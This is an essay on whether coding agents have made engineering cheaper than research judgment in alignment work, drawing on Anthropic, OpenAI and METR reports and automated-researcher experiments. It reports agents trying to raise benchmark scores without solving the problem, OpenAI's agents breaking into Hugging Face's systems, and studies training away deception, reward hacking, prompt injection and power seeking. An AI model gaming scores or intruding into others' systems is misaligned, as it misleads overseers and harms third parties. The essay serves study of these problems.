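# Engineering Skill and Research Judgment in AI Alignment: Is Their Relative Value Changing?

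## What engineering and research judgment mean in alignment work

Empirical alignment research is the branch of AI safety that uses experiments to study whether AI models do what their developers intend, and how to make them do it. Researchers train models, or use ones a company has already trained, and put them in situations where a fault would show. They might check whether a model lies when telling the truth would mean losing a reward, or whether a second model can catch it sabotaging a task. Alignment also has a theoretical branch that uses proofs and arguments. Empirical work needs software for almost everything, so it takes engineering skill to make an experiment work, as well as research judgment to choose which experiment to run.

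Coding agents (AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little supervision) now produce much of the code behind these experiments. Some researchers conclude that building things is becoming easy and that people who choose problems well and interpret results correctly will be scarce. Others think that engineering still limits how fast the field moves, or that people learn to interpret results only by building the experiments themselves. The disagreement matters to anyone deciding what to learn or whom to hire.

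### Two skills and two jobs

Engineering skill is the ability to build, run, debug and scale the code, data and infrastructure that an experiment needs. Research judgment is the ability to choose problems, design tests that could settle them, interpret results and know when to stop. Researchers often call it research taste.

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides the work of building a frontier model in much the same way. Engineering covers writing code, building infrastructure and supervising training, while research covers choosing experiments, interpreting their results and deciding what to try next. But the essay also describes how Anthropic's engineers get more open-ended work as they gain experience. A newcomer fixes a broken export button, a more experienced engineer finds out why a network slows down under load,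 and the most senior engineers decide what the team should build next quarter. That decision is part of an engineer's job and almost entirely a matter of judgment. Engineers have therefore always needed judgment about systems, and the dispute is specifically about judgment on research questions.

Job titles match these skills only loosely. Organisations hire research engineers mainly to build and run experiments and their infrastructure, and research scientists mainly to set research questions and interpret results. *The AI Roles Continuum* (Piskala, 2026) compares the public job descriptions of several large AI employers and finds that the two roles overlap, although research scientists typically need a doctorate and a publication record and research engineers typically do not. OpenAI asks research engineers to improve very large distributed training systems and also to build "the science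 behind the algorithms". Google DeepMind's research engineers lead work on new algorithmic methods. Anthropic gives all its technical employees one title, Member of Technical Staff, and reports that every one of its papers has engineers among its authors, often as first author. One new research scientist at Meta described what amounted to an ordinary software engineering interview. Job advertisements describe what employers want, which may differ from how their staff spend their time, but they are enough to show that the title "research engineer" does not imply a lack of research judgment.

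### Six phases of research

A finer division comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a newsletter post by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations by their tasks and skills, and economists use it to estimate which jobs AI will affect. Its entry for computer research scientists is too coarse to help here, because the first task listed, analysing problems and developing solutions involving hardware and software, covers nearly everything they do.

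The three authors therefore drew on the literature and brainstorming to make their own list of what people do inside a frontier AI company, with over sixty tasks in six categories. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a glossary entry on the proposal, names the categories as decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Each category has inputs and outputs; for run, the input might be a finished benchmark with its supporting code, and the output a set of results. The run category divides further into monitoring training runs for problems, maintaining the hardware, and keeping models available to users.

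Each task has a score from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 1, it is occasionally useful, such as for looking something up or polishing a draft. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task, but a human leads the work and reviews everything. At 3, it does large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a human supervises, corrects and approves the work. At 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

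These scores are the authors' estimates, which they call "quite subjective", and Epoch AI, which publishes the newsletter, notes that its posts give their authors' views and not necessarily the institute's. Even so, Anthropic adopted the scale for an index of how much of its own research and development Claude performs, as Mint reported in September 2026 in *AI's role in building AI surging?*

The list splits a task wherever AI might take over its parts at very different times. It makes finer divisions where a task calls for taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about how automatable those tasks are. This makes the list useful for asking whether judgment will take longer to automate than implementation, though three people's estimates cannot answer the question. The list describes work at a frontier company, where keeping a huge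 cluster running is a job in itself. A four-person alignment team does little of that and spends a larger share of its time on the other phases.

### One small experiment

Suppose such a team wants to know whether teaching a model one narrow bad habit makes it worse in general. The team prepares several thousand conversations in which an assistant recommends worthless dietary supplements. It then fine-tunes a model on them, which means training an already trained model a little further on a small set of new examples. Finally, it asks the model about unrelated things, such as tax, car repair, or a quarrel with a friend. If those answers have also become deceptive or harmful, the bad behavior has spread beyond supplements. The experiment and its numbers are imaginary, but the steps are ordinary.

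| Phase | What the team does | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Picks this question over others, and settles which answer would change how anyone trains models | Judgment |
| Design | Chooses the habit, the unrelated topics, the number of questions and the baseline, meaning the model that serves for comparison | Judgment, except that the baseline needs both |
| Build | Writes the conversations, the training script, the test questions and the instructions for a grader, a second model that scores the answers | Mostly engineering; the grader's instructions need a decision about what counts as harm |
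| Run | Starts the training, watches for faults, restarts crashed jobs, collects the answers | Engineering |
| Analyze | Reads the answers, computes the rates, and decides whether an odd result is a bug or a finding | Both |
| Communicate | Writes the paper, releases the code, states how far the result reaches | Judgment for the claims, engineering for code that others can rerun |

Choosing a baseline takes more than judgment in practice. Suppose the original model gives harmful answers to 2 of 100 unrelated questions and the supplement model gives them to 12 of 100. If the answers are independent draws, the standard error of this 10-percentage-point rise is about 3.5 points, so chance is a poor explanation and the team seems to have a publishable result.

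But developers train their models to be careful, and further training on almost anything may make them less so. A better baseline is the same model fine-tuned on an equal number of conversations about supplements that give sound advice. Suppose this model gives harmful answers to 9 of 100 questions. The bad advice then accounts for only 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4.3, so the team can't distinguish its effect from noise. To detect a gap of that size at two standard errors, the team would need roughly 830 questions for each model.

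Someone who has seen fine-tuning damage a model is more likely to think of the second baseline. That baseline is fair only if the two training runs match in everything except the quality of the advice. If the sound advice is twice as long as the bad advice, the model trained on it gets more training, and the comparison mixes the effect of the extra training with the effect of the advice's quality. The size of each training step and the number of passes through the data must also match. A researcher needs to be able to follow the training script to check that she got the baseline she asked for.

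Engineering skill and research judgment are also hard to separate when a result looks odd. Suppose the team runs the larger test and finds that the harmful answers cluster in the long questions. This could be a real finding if, perhaps, the training conversations were long and the habit appears whenever a new question resembles them. It could also be a bug. The evaluation script may cut off prompts beyond a set length, so that the model receives a question about mixing cleaning products without the final sentence, in which the user asks how to avoid dangerous fumes. The grader then correctly marks the answer as harmful.

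Checking takes a few minutes, since someone only has to print the exact text that reached the model. Knowing that scripts can cut off prompts is engineering knowledge. It takes judgment to be suspicious enough of the neat pattern to check, and to decide what to test next if the prompts are intact. A coding agent could print the prompts if asked, and might well think to do so unasked. Whether agents reliably think of such checks on research questions that come without a score is an empirical question.

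### When engineers were the scarce people

Five years ago, few people in the field would have said engineering skill was easy to come by. In November 2021 Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, published *AI safety needs great engineers*, an appeal for applicants which said that a shortage of engineers was limiting the company's safety work. Jones traced the shortage to OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-3 in May 2020. Until then, researchers could only predict what might go wrong with advanced AI. GPT-3 gave them a weak but real system to experiment on, but the experiments needed custom software of hundreds of thousands to millions of lines, and few people in AI safety had learned to handle projects of that size.

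The test Jones proposed for prospective applicants was whether they could, with a few weeks' work, write a new feature or fix a serious bug in a major machine learning library such as PyTorch. Six days later, in a notice to a mailing list titled *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers / Engineering at Anthropic*, Jones (2021) wrote that contributions of this kind were "what all our research reduces to". This evidence comes from an employer's recruiting pitch rather than a survey, though Jones reported hearing the same complaint from several other safety organisations.

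He argued that even a first prototype now required serious engineering, so the old arrangement, in which a scientist handed engineers a rough idea to clean up, no longer worked. Some of Anthropic's purest engineers spent weeks studying learning curves, the graphs of a model's error during training, and one of its purest researchers spent a week rewriting a communication protocol.

By 2024, opinion had begun to change. Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers for *Automation of AI R&D* and found that they considered engineering tasks easier to automate than generating ideas. They expected coding to be automated first, through better assistants and then autonomous agents, and most thought that AI able to solve the engineering tests of the time would speed up AI research considerably. In Jones's test, fixing a bug in a library, someone else supplies the goal. *When AI builds itself* describes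 this as the kind of engineering Claude can now take on even when nobody supplies the method.

### The claim in four premises

The claim that judgment is gaining on engineering rests on these premises:

1. Coding agents have made implementation cheap.
2. They have not made judgment cheap.
3. What stays scarce gains value when the things it works with become cheap.
4. People can acquire judgment without doing the engineering.

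The claim about relative value depends only on the premises about cost and scarcity. The advice people draw from it, to spend their years developing judgment and leave the code to agents, also depends on the premise that they can learn judgment without building experiments. If judgment comes from building experiments, newcomers who skip that work may end up with neither skill.

Anthropic states the two premises about cost almost explicitly. In its essay, it writes that the "doing" (writing the code, running the experiment and producing the result) "now costs almost nothing in human time", although it still uses computing power. It also writes that humans keep an advantage in research taste "for now". Anthropic has an interest in these claims because it sells a coding agent, and most of the evidence it supplies is internal, but it is also unusually well placed to know.

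Much depends on whether implementation includes reviewing code, which takes engineering skill. The essay warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that something like this has happened across the company, where even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce. On this evidence, producing code has become easy, but checking that it is right has not become easier to the same degree.

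METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data in 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's report as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This supports the premise about judgment for model training, which is related to alignment research but different from it. Planning to spend five years developing taste also assumes that AI will not acquire it soon, and Anthropic's essay suggests that taste may be one more ability that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny.

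The premise about scarcity is an economic one, and it depends on demand. Cheaper engineering does little to raise the value of research judgment unless laboratories then want much more research. Engineers may not lose out either. If experiments cost so little that laboratories run ten times as many, the parts of engineering that agents do badly may be in greater demand than before. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's hiring managers were placing more weight on autonomy and judgment relative to implementation, which fits the claim, though the finding concerns a single company.

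Two rival views reject the conclusion for different reasons. One holds that engineering still limits throughput, the number of sound experiments that a person or team completes in a given time. Its defenders can accept that agents write good code and still argue that someone must get the model, data, grader and hardware to work together, and notice when they stop. They can also cite an essay in which Anthropic argues that large-scale progress depends mostly on tools and resources, because these determine how many experiments people can run and how quickly the results arrive. Anthropic infers that much of AI progress can be automated, but a team whose tools keep breaking might instead conclude that it should hire an engineer.

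The other view is an objection to the premise about learning. On this view, researchers build intuition about models through hands-on engineering, so someone who has seen a truncated prompt ruin one experiment learns to suspect it in the next. The essay quotes an Anthropic employee who describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". One remark proves little, but it describes the loss that this view predicts.

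Better agents weaken the argument from throughput, because they take over more of the work of keeping experiments running, but not the argument from intuition. They may make that argument more pressing, since each new generation of researchers will have built less themselves.

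## What the AI companies say about how much of their work AI does

Most of the public evidence that implementation now takes little effort comes from AI companies. They most often quote the code share, the percentage of an organisation's new code that it attributes to AI. In October 2024 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Google put its share at about half by late 2025 and at 75 percent in 2026.

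Anthropic's share started lower and rose faster. Before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent Claude Code as a research preview, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that staff merged into the shared codebase. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of it.

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. This was wrong for software in general. Around the end of the six months, AI was writing only about half the code even at Google, which builds its own coding models. Whether the prediction held at Anthropic depends on the measure. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated that Claude writes 90 percent or more of the company's code, but fourteen months after the prediction the company claimed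 only "more than 80%" of merged code. Amodei was still much closer than anyone who expected the share to stay in single digits.

### What a code share counts

Anthropic explains the gap between 80 and 90 percent in a footnote to its essay. The leaders' estimate includes scripts and experimental code, while the lower figure covers only lines that staff merged to production and that the company can trace to Claude. The tracing misses some of what Claude wrote. The remaining lines also include code that software tools generate automatically, such as a list of the exact version of every library a program uses.

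Suppose, for example, that engineers merge 1,000 lines in a day, and the company traces 800 of them to Claude. Of the other 200, a tool generated 90, Claude wrote 30 that the tracing missed, and people typed 80. The company reports that Claude wrote 80 percent. But people and Claude together wrote only 910 of the lines, and Claude wrote 830 of those, or 91 percent. The company could honestly report either figure, but people who read the news may see only one. The Decoder, a technology news site, put "over 90" in its headline about the essay.

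The leaders' looser estimate may be more relevant to alignment research, because much of the code behind an experiment like the supplement study consists of scripts that a team runs a few times and never merges into a product. But the estimate is also less reliable, since it is an executive's impression and not a measurement.

Neither number measures who made the decisions. Suppose the supplement experiment takes 1,000 lines of code, 800 of them written by an agent, and involves 20 decisions that could change the conclusion. The researcher makes 16 of these decisions, including which habit to teach, which baseline to use, what counts as harm and how many questions to ask. The agent makes the other 4, such as how to handle a question that the grader fails to score. The agent has written 80 percent of the lines and made 20 percent of the decisions. If it had written the same functions in 1,800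 lines instead of 800, its share of the code would have risen to 90 percent with no change to the experiment.

The agent's 4 decisions could still do harm. One of them might be the maximum length of a prompt, which in the earlier example cut off the sentence about dangerous fumes and produced a false finding. The researcher may not know that the agent chose a maximum. So when AI writes a large share of the code, a person may still be making nearly every important choice, or the agent may be making a few important ones that nobody noticed.

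### More code and more output

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since it measures quantity and not quality. It also says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, so they have little reason to pad the count.

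Some of the additional code also does work that companies would not have assigned to an engineer. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to write them. Anthropic had presumably decided that the errors were not worth that much of an engineer's time, or it would have assigned someone to fix them. The fixes are valuable, but less valuable than four years of the work engineers are normally assigned.

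Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, estimates how much more research 8 times the code produces. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and finds that coding agents alone would then more than double a researcher's total output under every standard economic model he considers. He warns that others at METR disagree and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second human did.

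A simple case shows where a number like this comes from. Suppose a researcher used to divide her time equally between coding and everything else, and that her output depends on the two in the way economists call Cobb–Douglas:

output = √(code × other work)

If the code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, her output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If half of the new code is padding, though, the useful code has risen only fourfold and her output doubles. If three quarters of it is padding, the useful code has only doubled and her output rises by a factor of √2, or about 1.4.

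Under Cobb–Douglas, more code can at least partly make up for a shortage of other work. Commenters on Kwa's note also discussed the case in which it can't, because every experiment needs a fixed amount of both. Even if coding took no time, the researcher could then only double her output, because the other work would fill all her time. She would have no use for more than twice the code. An eightfold rise in code would mean that coding used to take at least seven eighths of her time, or that she doesn't need most of the new code. One commenter described something like the second possibility at their workplace, where a team could test more product ideas at lower cost but found good ones about as often as before.

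In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, as with no AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, so it left out fixes like the 800 above. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

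METR had more specific criticisms of an earlier staff survey. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, and it cited a survey of how staff used the model. METR judged that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the sample size and to the coarseness and framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still accepted the report's conclusion, based on other evidence.

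METR's review does not cover the March poll. Anthropic used the February survey to argue that its model could not yet automate research, and the March poll to show that a newer model was already speeding research up. So there is no reason to think that the faults METR found always exaggerate what AI can do. They make the answers noisy, and a larger sample reduces only some of that noise. Respondents in March still had to guess how much they would have produced without AI, and none of them had worked without it for some time.

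Better evidence arrived in November 2026 with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that, in informal polls on the company's Slack, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

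The two figures don't contradict each other because they measure different things. The 12 refers to a person's own work, and the 1.9 refers to how quickly the company's models improve, which also depends on computing power and on tasks that AI has barely accelerated. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad que antes* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and because gains for individuals don't produce equal gains for the company. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI use but called that number very uncertain. It also thought the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, partly because the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the improvement.

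Most of these figures come from the companies themselves. METR's assessment is the main exception, but only a partial one, because Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who responded to the report, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, ETV Bharat reported. He defended them, saying that publishing what drives the speedup would help other developers go faster.

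### How often agents finish a task

Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A second Claude model reads each session and counts it as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. Anthropic warns that changes in what people ask for can affect the rate in the short term.

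The company's example of an open-ended task is finding out why a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers. By testing one setting at a time, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag in about two hours. A person would have needed two or three days. The task was open-ended because nobody knew the cause, but everyone could tell whether a fix had worked by whether the jobs stopped crashing. There is no such signal for a question like whether a bad habit spreads from supplements to other subjects, so the researcher must decide what would count as an answer. The 76 percent is therefore strong evidence about debugging but weak evidence about research questions like this one.

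OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so eight hours spent on a mistaken approach count as much as eight hours spent solving the problem. The increase is still large, because before June agents ran for less time in total than people worked.

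Requests for technical help have fallen in one of the main channels where OpenAI's researchers ask other teams for support. The company knows of no other channel run by people where the questions have gone instead. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting report lower attendance, and one has stopped holding them. These declines are more persuasive evidence than the running time, because researchers who need help have an incentive to ask whoever solves their problem. Debugging infrastructure is engineering work, and researchers apparently now get much of that help from agents instead of colleagues.

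OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's six phases of research. Research and infrastructure code dominated in January. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the tokens (word fragments) that agents produced. This fits OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. But tokens, like lines of code, are a poor measure of decisions, because a plan for a month of a team's work can fit on one page. Planning would be a small fraction of the tokens even if agents did all of it.

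By its own measurements, OpenAI has also reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can take on clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person several days. In the six months before the post, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

A second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November with the subtitle *The jagged frontier*, reports how often agents succeeded without human help. On tasks of two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Part of the change may come from researchers delegating different tasks. The rates overstate the improvement if researchers have learned to avoid delegating what agents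 do badly, but understate it if they now trust agents with harder work of the same length.

These rates are much lower than Anthropic's 76 percent, but the comparison means little. Anthropic groups tasks by how open-ended they are, while OpenAI groups them by how long a person would need to do them. Each company also uses its own AI to judge success, and nobody outside the companies has applied the same standard to both.

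OpenAI's breakdown by type of work is more useful. The table combines rates from OpenAI's post with rates from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Communication and analysis are broad categories, while most of the other rows are narrower tasks.

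| Work | Estimated success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running models for users) | 25% |

Analysis is nearer the top and the building tasks are nearer the bottom, almost the reverse of what we would expect if engineering skill were always plentiful and judgment always scarce. This may be because researchers give agents the routine parts of analysis, such as computing rates and drawing graphs, and do the difficult interpretation themselves. It may also be easier to satisfy someone with a summary than with a serving system that has to work. Either way, agents fail at a good deal of engineering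 when nobody helps them. The 29 percent figure for environments matters especially for alignment, because testing whether a model will sabotage a task requires building a setting in which it could.

TechRadar reports that agents at OpenAI still have trouble with software quality, planning experiments and producing reliable results, and that tasks which look complete can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. A researcher who can't recognise those mistakes gets less from the agents than their success rates suggest.

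### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index that tries to measure how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does, not only how much of the code it writes. Mint reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of this work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that the work reached level 4 on Epoch AI's automation scale, where a human still supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

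According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026. It organised them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned each task a level of AI contribution. Because Anthropic's own product supplied both the evidence and the grades, the 26 percent figure could be well off if Claude consistently overestimates or underestimates its contribution, even if the upward trend is real.

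The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent also depends on where the scale sets the boundaries between levels. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement in the models could have moved a quarter of the work across that boundary in six months. More than 64 percent of the work is at level 3, where AI still needs close human direction. For tasks such as building infrastructure, giving that direction takes engineering skill.

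The index also shows that the share of code an AI writes is a poor measure of how much of the work it leads. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of Anthropic's merged code in May but led only about a quarter of the research and development in August.

### What the figures establish about cheap implementation

There is good evidence that coding agents have greatly reduced the human time it takes to produce working code at Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies report a large change within about a year, though they use different methods and have different products to sell. OpenAI's researchers also ask their colleagues for less help, which suggests the change is real. In one internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan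 casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

An alignment group outside the big AI companies can't assume that matching OpenAI's use of agents for implementation will cost almost nothing. At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, up from $1,500 in September, and its 90th-percentile researcher used $23,000. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000, which would pay for at least one engineer at most nonprofit research groups. However, OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, and a small team can work with far fewer agents.

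OpenAI's staff seem to think the expense is worthwhile. In OpenAI's survey of 101 respondents, the median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. In a separate question, the median was 30 percent of the team's computing power. These trades were hypothetical, and people at a company that makes coding agents may value them more than others do.

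None of the figures isolates alignment teams, but Anthropic does report how much of its computing power goes to safety work. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power for AI research and development, and about 12 percent of the computing power for research that AI itself carried out. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because, if work helped safety and capabilities equally, the company counted it as capabilities work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. The higher share could mean that safety researchers rely on agents more than their colleagues do. But it could also mean only that the second figure leaves out the largest training experiments, since safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models.

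OpenAI instead reports human effort on alignment. Its researchers' documented workweeks on safety and alignment grew by 77 percent between January and September, through new hires and transfers from other work. This was the largest absolute increase among its major research areas. Agents clearly hadn't made these people unnecessary. However, the growth doesn't show what agents could do for alignment research, because much of it came after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI would have wanted more people on safety after that regardless of what agents could do.

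OpenAI's interviews come closest to describing how people and agents divide the work on safety. Infobae reports that, for the company's two most recent major models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, safety monitoring researchers credited people with every core idea they named, while models helped implement those ideas. For the newer model, researchers in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights.

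## What agents achieve when the alignment problem comes with a score

Agents have themselves come up with many of the ideas on scored problems. In these problems, someone sets the goal and the measure of success in advance so that a program can grade each attempt.

The simplest example is a test that Anthropic runs whenever it releases a model. The new model receives code that trains a small AI model, and must make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the original correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 reached about 3 times the original speed on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

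Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that real training runs have not become 52 times faster. Removing a wasteful step that takes up 90 percent of the running time makes code ten times as fast, while careful code may leave only a few percent to gain. The comparison between models is more informative because they all took the same test. But the work is pure engineering, and judging whether an attempt succeeded takes only a clock and a set of checks.

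### A weak teacher and a strong student

Researchers have also turned a few alignment questions into scored problems. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues described giving one of these to a team of agents, partly because Anthropic had more research directions than people to pursue them. The question is how people could train AI systems more capable than themselves, given that some of their feedback would be wrong. In the experiment, a small language model stood in for the human teacher, and one with about eight times as many parameters stood in for the more capable student.

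Both models had to judge which of two chat responses was better. The floor is the teacher's accuracy on new questions, and the ceiling is the accuracy of a copy of the student trained on correct answers. The open problem is how to train another copy using only the teacher's answers. A student that imitates its teacher perfectly also learns the teacher's mistakes, so a good training method has to draw on what the student already knows.

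The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the student could reach 80 percent if trained on correct answers. A student that reaches 64.6 percent has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points, for a score of 0.23. One that reaches 79.4 percent scores 0.97. A score of 0 means the student ended up no better than its teacher.

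Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. The researchers gave each agent its own workspace with the correct answers removed. The agents posted findings to a shared forum, copied one another's code, and sent predictions to a server that returned a score. They reached 0.97 after five days and about 800 agent-hours, which cost roughly $18,000.

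The researchers gave each agent a different starting point, such as examining the student's internal workings or weighting some training examples more heavily. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the study, describes these prompts as intentionally ambiguous, but they helped a great deal. Without them, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached just under three times the human score. More detailed instructions did harm, because a fixed workflow of proposing, planning and coding kept the agents from running a small test of an idea before committing to a full experiment.

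Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the teacher's answers that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them in smaller steps. It scored 0.68. The two researchers had also tried training on confident answers, so much of the improvement may have come from details that take many attempts to get right.

The best method also worked on two subjects the agents had not used in their search, recovering 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. When the researchers tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. The summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report says it had scored 0.78 on the chat task. The full headline of The Decoder's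 *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* says the results "vanished in production". That is strong wording for one trial of one method, though Anthropic itself concludes that agents tend to exploit opportunities specific to the models and data they are given. The agents also tried to raise their scores without solving the problem, in ways none of the researchers had predicted.

### Ten alignment failures

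Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested agents on a wider range of problems. They chose ten well-known faults in language models and, for each one, a small model that showed it clearly. Each team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to train away one of the faults.

The agents could change almost anything about the training. They wrote or collected the data, chose what the training rewarded, and could intervene directly in the model's internal activity. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The agents could not use data from the benchmarks (the standard tests that produced their scores) or have Claude or any larger model write the training examples. Another copy of Claude enforced these rules by reading each attempt's code before it ran. The team worked for up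 to 48 hours, with a shared survey of published methods and a shared leaderboard of its own results.

Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the new method had closed:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the values and takes the root. Suppose a method closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third. The ordinary average is 57 percent, but the geometric mean is 40 percent. If the third benchmark doesn't improve, the method scores zero. An agent therefore can't score well by fixing one version of a fault and ignoring the others. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability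 to follow instructions.

The table shows the results of the main runs. The last two columns concern the human proposals, which covered seven of the ten faults.

| Fault | Gap closed by best agent method | Human proposals | Hours until agents passed the best one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the user's goal) | 96% | 5 | 0.0 |
| Deception | 82% | 6 | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | 3 | 2.8 |
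| Jailbreaks (helping with disguised harmful requests) | 67% | 7 | 14.5 |
| Social bias | 60% | 4 | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | none | |
| Power seeking | 41% | 1 | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | 40% | none | |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | none | |
| Sycophancy (caving to the user's opinion) | 26% | 4 | 7.4 |

For each fault, the researchers had set aside one more benchmark that the agents never saw. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten of these benchmarks. The researchers also used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior and a judge rates the worst behavior that results. In these tests, the trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every fault.

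The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the ones the agents had trained. The ratio was 4.7 in the power-seeking test and 4.5 in the deception test. The tests on larger models slightly favored the methods, because the researchers had used the same hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to try.

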